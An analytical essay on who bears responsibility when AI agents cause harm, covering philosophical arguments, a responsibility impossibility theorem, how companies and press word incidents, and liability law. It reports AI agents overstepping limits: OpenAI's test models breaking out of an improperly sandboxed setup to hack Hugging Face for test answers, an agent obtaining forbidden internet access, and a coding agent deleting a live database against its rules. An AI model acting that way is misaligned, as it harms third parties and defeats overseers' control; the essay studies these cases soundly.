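Chan and colleagues make two claims, and the easier one to defend is that responsibility doesn't pass to the machine. A credit model can't understand a complaint, feel guilty or pay compensation. They also cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) about fictional AI robots, in which people tended to hold the developers morally responsible, not the robots.

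It is harder to show that people's responsibility doesn't shrink, because people can lose responsibility without the system gaining it. When the Mars vehicle falls into its hole, neither the technician nor the vehicle is to blame. If blame requires control, and a more agentic system reduces people's control, then it could also reduce their blame. Chan and colleagues don't work through this problem, but the replies to Matthias provide most of an answer. A more agentic system usually reduces people's control over its particular actions, but they still control whether to release it, what it can access and how carefully they test it, and they can be fully responsible for those choices.

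Giving a system more agency may even increase the care people owe. An operator who gives an agent the password to a live database has more reason to check what it has permission to do than one who only asks it for advice.

A developer is probably partly to blame when a system does harm, but Chan and colleagues think economic incentives and a company culture of pressing ahead matter too.

### The comparison with an employer

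Chan and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for an agent they don't fully control. Their example is employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The comparison works well because an employer sets the goal, leaves much of the method to the employee and profits from the work. The employer also chooses whom to hire, what training to give and what access to allow. People still hold a delivery company responsible for its drivers, even though it can't predict every turn they take.

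Negligent hiring, though, concerns only the employer's own fault, such as giving a driving job to somebody with a long record of crashes. It is therefore a reason to blame a bank that buys a model without checking it, but not to hold a careful bank responsible for its model's mistakes. That would require something closer to vicarious liability, under which employers must pay for some wrongs by employees even if the employers did nothing wrong.

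The comparison is also imperfect, because a human employee shares the responsibility. A driver who steals a parcel can lose their job, go to prison and feel ashamed, and knowing this gives most drivers a reason not to steal. Software faces no comparable consequences, so the people around it have to take all the precautions.

Baum and colleagues note that a manager can also ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and correct them if they don't. New staff pick up unwritten rules from colleagues and their professional training. An AI agent lacks this background, and it may answer questions well but still not act accordingly. The PocketOS agent, for example, could quote the rule against destructive commands after breaking it.

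An employee usually has one employer, but it may be unclear who an AI agent's employer is. The PocketOS deletion involved the company that gave the agent its task, the maker of the code editor, the developer of the model and the host of the database. Thousands of companies may also use the same model at once. A fault in a popular credit model can affect applicants at every bank that uses it, whereas a careless loan officer makes mistakes at one branch. This is a reason to expect more care from a model's designer than from someone who trains a single employee.

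There may even be no employer to answer for the harm. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law allows a court to seize the ship and sell it to pay the victim, and they suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. This would compensate the victim, but it wouldn't help find a person to blame. The lack of an owner also doesn't excuse the person who set the agent up to run indefinitely.

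### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, use a mathematical model to argue that in some groups of people and AI agents, nobody can divide up responsibility properly. For each type of outcome, they give every member of the group a share of the responsibility. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** Only members whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
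2. **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they knew and did.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one member has more than a trivial share.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, an AI system recommends a treatment, a doctor responds, and the response changes what the system recommends next. The model also assumes that the loop eventually settles down and each agent acts partly as its supervisor would want and partly on its own policy.

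Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. The other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops, and let n be the number of members in the smallest loop. The four axioms can't all hold if

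Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The proof relies on the earlier claim that there are some outcomes nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. These outcomes depend only on the loop's n members, so by the first axiom only they can have a share of the responsibility. By the second axiom, each share is at most 1 − Λ, so the shares total at most n(1 − Λ). The fourth axiom requires them to total 1. With three members and Λ at 0.7, they total at most 0.9, which leaves at least 10 per cent of the responsibility with nobody. An extra audit or a new oversight board can't change this unless it makes the agents less autonomous.

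### Do real organisations meet the conditions?

Nobody has shown that one does. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented examples, and none of them crosses the threshold.

| Example | Lowest autonomy (Λ) | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital with five doctors and three AI agents | 0.175 | 0.667 | Well below |
| Trading firm with ten staff and eight AI agents | 0.621 | 0.667 | Just below |
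| Government office where officials review all AI output | Not needed | None, because there is no loop | Theorem doesn't apply |

The trading firm crosses the threshold only when its agents are given still more autonomy. Running the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups tested whether the calculations agree with the theorem, but not whether the theorem describes real organisations.

We can make a rough estimate for coding agents. A developer and an agent who respond to each other form a loop of two, so the threshold is 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest using records of approvals to estimate how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would accept. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve more than 90 per cent of the agent's requests, which would put that number below 0.1. The product can't be higher than that number, so the pair would be far below the threshold. But if many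 users approve requests without reading them, we can't tell from the records what they would have wanted.

The axioms are also open to question, especially the second. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody on the way home, and does. The second axiom limits the driver's share of the responsibility to 0.1 per cent and leaves the other 99.9 per cent with nobody, although no AI is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such results below their threshold by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is often false for rare harms.

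The step that limits foresight to 1 − Λ is doubtful too. If a trading loop loses money on 19 days out of 20, its staff can foresee a loss on any given day with 95 per cent probability, even if they can't predict a single trade. With Λ at 0.7, the theorem would limit their foresight to 30 per cent. Tibebu and Shemtaga, like Matthias, conclude too quickly that people who can't predict a system's actions can't foresee the harm.

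If two people push a car off a cliff together, each may be fully to blame. Completeness instead treats responsibility as a fixed amount that people have to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

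In another respect the theorem is too lenient, because it allows AI agents to have shares of the responsibility. The relevant loop in the hospital has one doctor and two AI agents. For some outcomes, the theorem limits the doctor's share to 82.5 per cent, so at least 17.5 per cent must go to software. The hospital passes the test, but a patient who wants a person to answer for all of the harm would be disappointed.

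Different assumptions can lead to the opposite result. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider parties who each act once, in turn, and know what the earlier ones did. Two factories each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms would kill the fish in a river. Factory A dumps its load, and factory B then decides whether to dump its own. Neither is responsible in the strict sense of having been able to guarantee that the fish would live, because B might have dumped its load whatever A did, and by B's turn A had already dumped enough to kill them.

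But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible if it hadn't. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. They prove that if n parties act in this way, at least one of them is always responsible at some level no higher than n.

A supplier and a bank can be in much the same position. If the supplier says that its loans all came from one town where people rarely change jobs, the bank can compare that town with the city, and is to blame if it doesn't. If the supplier hides this, the bank may have no practical way to find the problem, and the supplier is to blame for that.

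## Does saying that a system acted on its own excuse the people behind it?

Suppose the bank writes to a rejected applicant that "the system was unable to approve your application". That is true in a sense, but it leaves out everyone who made a choice. The supplier chose the old loans used to train the model, a manager set the cut-off score, and somebody decided to send refusals without review. If the bank had written "We refused your application because our scoring model rated you below our limit", the applicant would know whom to complain to, and the letter would be only slightly longer.

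Nissenbaum lists blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability, and some critics think that calling software an "agent" makes it easier to blame. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" deliberately, so they had to answer these critics. In 2026 the argument moved from academic papers to the news, when OpenAI, journalists and an American regulator disagreed about who had acted when AI agents broke into other people's systems.

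### Sociotechnical blindness

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and decisions that shape an AI system. In their terms, a computational artefact is a program and any machinery attached to it, while an AI system also includes the people who launch, monitor and maintain the artefact and the institutions they work in. Someone still has to decide to launch a drone that selects its own targets.

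They think the word "autonomous" causes much of the trouble. A program might buy shares in whichever company scores best on a fixed list of criteria. If two companies tie, it could ask its user, pick the older company, or toss a virtual coin. Engineers call the program more autonomous if it breaks the tie itself while running, without asking a person. But the public may take "autonomous" to mean that the program has free will and interests that no programming can restrain.

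Johnson and Verdicchio accept that such programs can be unpredictable but argue that design limits what can happen. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can't predict its path across the room, but can be sure it won't climb the walls. Microsoft's chatbot on Twitter learned racial slurs from other users, but it didn't learn to use internet banking. Better testing might also have prevented the slurs.

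Johnson and Verdicchio use the same reasoning against Matthias's responsibility gap. In one of his examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then gallops into a small child. Matthias thinks nobody could have foreseen this. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who made the dog able to gallop and gave it the goal of saving power should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. They argue that releasing a robot that can hurt people "is a human act", and that those who release it are responsible for the consequences.

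### The myth of AI agency

Daniel Leufer's website AI Myths makes a similar case against headlines such as "AI can now design cities". The researchers in that story had used machine learning to analyse survey answers about which streets people found beautiful, and then to edit pictures of ugly streets to match those preferences. Someone who reads only the headline may wonder whether to let AI design cities, but a reader who knows about the survey can ask whether the people who rated the streets resembled the people who live in them.

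The wording can also hide the work people do. Leufer borrows the writer Astra Taylor's term "fauxtomation" for products that seem automatic but rely on unseen workers, such as the staff who listen to recordings from voice assistants to find mistakes. Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 harmful myths about AI* says the myth "diffuses accountability when AI does something harmful".

This also happens outside headlines. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that companies market chatbots as "assistants" and that some legislation describes tools as "making" consequential decisions.

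### Control over the range of actions

Johnson and Verdicchio claim that the behaviour of computers is "in the control of the humans that design them" because designers set the range of possible outputs. But setting the range doesn't give designers control over which output the system produces in a particular case. The supplier of the bank's model can guarantee that every score will fall between 300 and 850 without knowing who will get 612.

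Limits on what a system can do also give little protection when the range of possible actions is wide. A vacuum cleaner has only wheels and a brush, but a coding agent can run almost any command that its access allows. PocketOS's agent couldn't act outside its range, but that did little to protect the company. An agent with a browser and a stored password might be able to reach a bank account, which the Twitter chatbot could not do.

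Their claim about responsibility still holds despite these objections, because releasing an unpredictable machine is as much a human act as releasing a predictable one. They also agree with Chan and colleagues more than the quotation suggests. They describe AI research as designing artefacts that can reach a goal "without having their course of action fully specified by a human programmer", which is nearly Chan and colleagues' definition of underspecification. The two groups disagree mostly about what to call this.

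### The reply from Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues share the critics' concerns about hidden labour and hidden human choices, but they fear that people who deny that AI has agency won't notice when they are giving up their own.

A bank manager who thinks of the scoring model as office software, like a word processor, will check that it runs and that the licence is up to date. She may not ask who now decides which people in the city get loans, though she probably would if the bank had handed the same decisions to a new employee.

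Chan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), in which a robot led each participant to a meeting room. The researchers then filled the hallway with smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the participants had to choose whether to follow the robot out. All 26 did, although half had seen it navigate badly on the way to the room. Chan and colleagues interpret this as people trusting the robot because they attributed its behaviour to a designer they assumed was competent. If so, people can make dangerous mistakes even when they see a machine's behaviour as the work of the humans who designed it.

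The reply shows that people need some way to talk about decisions they have delegated, but it doesn't show that "agency" is the best word. The manager doesn't need a view of what the model is to ask which decisions the bank has delegated. A narrow definition of agency can work in a research paper that states it on the first page, but a company announcing that its "agent" did something doesn't usually include the definition.

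Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents Without Agency* that AI researchers wrongly treat agency purely as a property of an individual. The PocketOS case gives them some support, since what the agent could do depended on the token it found as well as on the model. Chan and colleagues can accommodate this, because directness of impact already depends on how people deploy a system.

### Neither a tool nor a full agent

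The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* calls this view erroneous but increasingly dominant, and argues that AI is a tool. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rejects both labels because neither helps people judge such systems well.

Crook rates systems on eight dimensions of agency drawn from philosophy, biology, psychology and AI research. A video recommender would score high on goal-directedness, because all of it has been trained to increase viewing time, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It would score low on having a body and on reflecting on its own goals, and only low to moderate on acting unprompted.

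People mostly recognise agents by their bodies, movement and persistence over time. A jogger who meets a growling dog slows down and perhaps takes another path. A video feed gives no such warning, even though it may work against what the user wants, for example by keeping them up when they want an early night. Crook argues that people take too little care with such systems because they don't sense that anything is pursuing a goal.

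The argument is plausible, but the last step needs better evidence. Crook shows that recommenders are associated with excessive viewing, but not that people would watch less if they thought of the recommender as an agent. Crook calls this second claim the most contentious part of the case and asks for experiments. If the experiments support it, one remedy would be a law requiring companies to tell users that the system is partly an agent.

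With today's AI agents, people may make the opposite mistake and overestimate the system's agency. The Replit agent wrote that it had panicked, which encourages people to imagine a frightened employee. Crook accepts that people can overestimate agency as well as underestimate it. The public may therefore forget who switched on a product if it is called an agent, though calling it a tool may make its operator careless about what it can do.

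### Do descriptions change whom people blame?

The critics' charge is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described picture-making software to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. Those who read about an agent gave less responsibility to the artist who used the software and more to the technologist behind it. The wording shifted responsibility between people as well as towards the machine. Calling the system an agent might therefore help an operator shift blame to its supplier, but it would hardly help a company that both built and ran the system.

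Replacing a person with an algorithm seems to protect companies from blame. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) ran eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring, published as *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. They were also less likely to attribute a prejudiced motive to the algorithm than to a person. The studies varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, but did not vary how the company described it.

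In three experiments by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), people blamed an AI system more when the harm seemed intentional, but they also blamed the company and, most of all, the developers. In two of the experiments, the belief that the AI could have feelings explained why people blamed it, but the belief that it could reason and pursue goals did not. So a company might shift more blame to its agent by writing that it "panicked" than by calling it autonomous.

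Other work has measured trust rather than blame. In studies with 397 and 622 people, Langer and colleagues (2022) described a decision system using different terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term affected how complex the system seemed and how much people trusted it. Candrian and Scherer (2024) found in three studies that users reacted more favourably to an error when the system was called "AI" rather than an "algorithm". Crook cites both papers and calls this kind of evidence merely suggestive.

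The experiments show that descriptions can change people's judgments, but they don't show that calling a system autonomous reliably excuses its maker. None of them tested the sort of statement a company makes after an accident. A better test would give everyone the same facts about an incident and tell half of them that "our agent went rogue" and the other half that "we lost control of our agent". It should also vary whether participants learn about warnings the company had missed, since learning about human mistakes might easily affect their judgments more than the wording does.

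### Who broke into Hugging Face?

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most early reports made the models the subject of the sentence describing the hack, including Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). A later column by Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, attributed the hack to OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August.

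| Source | Wording | Who acts | What the phrase leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July | "driven by a combination of OpenAI models" | The models | Who set up the test |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | "We had a significant security incident" | Nobody | Who broke into what |
| Forlini | "autonomously decided to hack another company" | The models | What task they had |
| Fatimah | "went rogue" | The models | Whether anyone could have prevented it |
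| Claims Journal | "inadvertently hacked" | The models, by accident | Whose accident it was |
| Zweifel-Keegan | "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face" | OpenAI | Whether anyone there intended it |
| OpenAI, August | "dangerous actions that no human directed" | AI agents | What people did besides giving directions |

The articles do include some of what the phrase leaves out. Claims Journal, for example, also reports that the models were running with lower guardrails for the test. But "inadvertently" is a poor word for what the models did, and if it fits anything, it fits what OpenAI did. By OpenAI's account, the models were looking for answers to the test and searched for ways to get them from Hugging Face.

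Zweifel-Keegan's full phrase is more informative because it adds that "improperly sandboxed hacker bots" carried out the hack. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, so the reader learns that software broke in and that OpenAI had failed to contain it.

OpenAI's own posts describe several human choices. The company asked the models to break into practice software. It left off safeguards it uses on its public products, to measure the models' full hacking ability. A team had noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May. In early July OpenAI dealt with a related security problem and then resumed the tests, although the leaders who handled that problem had not understood the significance of the earlier signs.

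OpenAI identifies who was responsible in only some of these passages. In July, it wrote that the safeguards "were intentionally not enabled". In August, it wrote "we did not enable the same level of safeguards", which makes clear who made the choice. But in the August post it also wrote that the wider implications of the early signs "were not yet understood", without naming anyone who should have understood them.

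Some commentators think companies use such language to escape blame. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that "autonomous behavior" works as a final explanation that seems to account for a failure but identifies nobody responsible. This is a fair criticism of a company that explains nothing further. OpenAI did explain further, and its August post contains much of the evidence that critics of its decisions would need.

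### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Texas on 25 September 2026, before the FTC reportedly began investigating OpenAI and others, an interviewer asked him about a different case, in which an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health website in Australia. According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), Ferguson promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning talking about AI agents as if they were people with their own desires.

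Ferguson said that AI companies had often announced that agents broke loose, but that audit trails, the records of what people and software did, later showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He mentioned a joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is astonished when it does. He thought the person who wielded the hammer should suffer the consequences.

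This is only partly right about Hugging Face. OpenAI told its models to hack something, so its staff shouldn't have been astonished that they tried. But OpenAI says it told them to hack practice software, and that nobody told them to attack another company. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, but Ferguson's quoted remarks don't identify which audit trails he had in mind, so they give no reason to reject its account.

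The comparison with a hammer also hides what makes these cases difficult, which is that an agent can act in places its operator didn't intend. An operator who thinks of an agent as a hammer may see no need to limit which passwords it has, and Chan and colleagues worry about this kind of carelessness.

Ferguson is more convincing when he concludes that people must answer for what happened, but that conclusion shouldn't depend on whether anyone told the system to do it. If it did, a company could escape blame by producing an audit trail with no such instruction in it. The PocketOS deletion would be nobody's fault, since nobody asked for it. But people can be to blame for ignoring warnings, for example, even if every instruction they wrote was harmless.

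Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, sympathises with Ferguson's argument but notes that PocketOS complicates it, because the agent broke its written rules without exceeding its access. Brinsa separates the company that develops a product, the company that deploys it and the person who makes a request. Suppose an employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send emails without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to a stranger, the employee's instruction explains very little of what went wrong.

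### Wording that reports both

An accurate description includes both what the software did that nobody asked for and who set the task, who granted the access and who chose to go ahead.

| Case | Wording that hides the choices | Wording that includes them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank | "The system refused 1,940 good customers" | "The bank used a model in the city without checking it there, and sent out its refusals without review. The model had learned to reject people with new jobs, a rule that nobody chose" |
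| PocketOS | "A rogue agent deleted a company's database" | "PocketOS kept a token with full access where its coding agent could find it, and Railway accepted deletions without confirmation. The agent deleted the live database, which nobody had asked it to do" |
| Hugging Face | "OpenAI's models decided to hack another company" | "OpenAI told models to hack practice software, with safeguards reduced, and resumed testing after staff had seen warning signs. The models then broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do" |

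The longer versions still make the software the subject of some verbs. Rewriting the last one as "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would name the responsible company but suggest that somebody there planned the attack. It would also hide the loss of control, which is the reason other companies should check their own tests. Ferguson's wording has the same drawback, since a company that believes agents only do as they are told has little reason to prepare for one that doesn't.

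Verbs such as "chose" and "decided" do little harm if they mean only that the software selected one of several actions, and if the description also covers what people did. "Went rogue" is worse, because it suggests a motive and implies that the agent had been under control until it rebelled. It is best to replace "autonomous" with what it means in the particular case, such as "without asking for approval".

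Outsiders can write such descriptions only when they have the facts. OpenAI's first post mentioned the reduced safeguards, but only its August post mentioned the signs from May. A careful reporter in July could not have included those signs, but could have written that OpenAI had not yet explained whether anybody had noticed a problem before the break-in.

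## How does the law treat harm that no person chose?

At least one company has tried to blame its software in a legal case. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could pay the full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the airline argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

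In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The ruling, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), describes the chatbot as "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

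The tribunal summarized Air Canada's argument as implying that the airline's chatbot was a "separate legal entity". News reports made the case famous by attributing the phrase to the airline, which may never have put it that way. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were easy. A company had given a customer false information on its own website, so the tribunal didn't need to know whether anybody had chosen the false statement. Cases are harder when software does something that a careful company might not have expected.

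### What the victim has to prove

How much a lack of control helps a defendant depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | What somebody must prove | Does a lack of control help the defendant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the victim reasonable care and failed to take it, and this caused the harm | Yes, if a careful person could not have foreseen or prevented the harm |
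| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Usually not, although foresight can matter in judging a design |
| Vicarious liability | An employee did something wrong in the course of the job | No, the employer pays however careful it was |
| Offence of intent | The defendant knew or intended what the law forbids | Yes, often decisively |

Negligence is closest to ordinary ideas about blame. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that people breach their duty of care when they create an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. Someone can therefore be negligent in handing a task to a system whose behavior they can't predict, as long as the danger was foreseeable.

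Product liability is often strict, so the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A company that sells a kettle with a cracked handle is liable for the resulting burn even if its inspectors did everything right. Courts also apply strict liability to owners of dangerous animals and to abnormally dangerous activities. If the flaw is in the kettle's design, though, courts may ask whether a safer design was practical, which raises some of the same questions as asking whether the company took reasonable care.

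Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that another person commits while doing delegated work. AI agents also do delegated work, but the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit a wrong. To hold an employer vicariously liable for harm caused by an AI agent, a court would have to find an employee who did something wrong, such as ignoring an alarm, or extend the doctrine to machines.

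### California's AB 316

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. The law defines AI broadly enough to cover both the bank's credit model and a coding agent.

The text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) still allows defendants to use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to show that somebody else was at fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had feared that courts would exclude this evidence.

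AB 316 is therefore narrower than it may sound. A defendant can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that no careful company would have expected what happened, even though both arguments may rest on the same facts. The law probably matters most for causation. Courts sometimes excuse a careless person if someone else's unforeseeable act came between the carelessness and the harm, and a defendant can no longer use its own AI's behavior as that intervening act.

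Legislators' staff were somewhat inconsistent about how much the bill would change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability" and removed a theoretical defence that would probably have failed anyway. But the committee also thought the bill could matter when nobody could trace an AI tool's action to a human design choice. It quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that AI acted unforeseeably. The final law doesn't go that far, because it expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

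The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant who had used the barred defence successfully, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried and failed. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, discussed the law seven months after it took effect but cited no court decision that applied it. The law may mainly help victims by sparing them an argument over this defence, but they still have to prove every part of their case.

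### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has changed the basis of liability for at least some kinds of harm. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

The directive counts software as a product, which had long been disputed. This includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

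Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That made sense for products like kettles, which change little after they are sold. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

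Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This almost directly addresses Matthias's example of the lift system that keeps learning.

The executive stuck waiting on the 34th floor would still get no compensation. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, but not property or data that people use only for work. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a missed meeting or a wrongly refused loan, or discrimination alone.

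Foresight still matters under the directive. Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can limit this defence. This test is stricter than the one for negligence, because reasonable care by the manufacturer's own staff is not enough to meet it.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the harms that the first directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Somebody who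 loses money because of a faulty credit model must therefore rely on national law, which differs between countries, or on other EU rules such as those on data protection.

### Hacking law and intent

Lack of control helps defendants most when an offence requires intent. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation and obtain information from it. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that the problem is the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in.

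Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the agents could have carried out the break-in without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for a charge over such incidents. The department's guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

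Other lawyers see possible ways around this. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argues that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they might. He thinks that after several incidents, a company that lets it happen again has acted knowingly. This is a good argument that the company was negligent, because negligence requires only a foreseeable risk. It is a weaker argument that the company violated the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break out isn't the same as knowing that today's test will end in a break-in at a particular company.

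Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company might be liable under the CFAA's recklessness provision if it deliberately disabled safeguards on a model built to exploit software and left the model connected, even indirectly, to the internet. But the wording they quote covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly causes damage", so the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

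Their precedents have the same limit, because neither case involved software that chose a target nobody had in mind. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. He had meant it to enter other people's computers. In 2021 a court let a case against Porsche go ahead over a remote software update that the company had meant to send and that had allegedly damaged a car.

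Alston & Bird separate three situations. A person who tells an agent to hack somebody has used a tool to commit a crime. If a person gives a capable agent a vague goal and it breaks into a system, the case may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was, and on "wilful blindness", a doctrine that treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. The hardest case is an agent that does something nobody expected. Even then, ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could count against the company.

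One civil case suggests that courts can apply the CFAA to agents when the company's own knowledge is clear. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser used customers' passwords, with their permission, to shop in their Amazon accounts. Amazon said the browser kept doing this after it had told Perplexity to stop. A court found that Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims and issued a preliminary injunction, which was on hold during an appeal as of July 2026. The case concerned Perplexity's own decisions, so it offers little guidance on an agent that surprises its operator.

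The Hugging Face incident has also reached a court. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order that keeps OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". AB 316 might not help the group much, since it concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than the group's.

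### The FTC investigation

The FTC, the consumer protection agency that Ferguson chairs, can instead act against unfair or deceptive business practices, generally without proving that anyone intended harm. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

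By 15 October the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). None of these steps is a finding that a company broke the law.

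The FTC would still have to show that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive. A practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and the immediate victim of the best-known break-in was a company. Deception may be easier to prove if a company promised safeguards it didn't have. Ferguson has also read the agency's powers narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed penalising Rytr for making a writing tool that other people could use to write fake reviews. The new investigation is more consistent with that view where the company ran the agents itself.

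### Five hundred cancelled orders

The law's treatment of such harm depends heavily on the kind of claim, as an imaginary example shows. An online shop in California sells household and medical goods, and tells an AI agent to cancel duplicate orders. The agent treats any second order from the same address within a month as a duplicate, and cancels 500 genuine orders. The shop refunds the customers, but they pay an average of $40 more to buy the goods elsewhere, or $20,000 in total. One customer with diabetes runs out of glucose test strips and ends up in hospital.

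| Rule | Who might pay | What somebody must prove | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | The shop | It had accepted the order and didn't deliver | The best claim for most customers, unless the shop's terms let it cancel |
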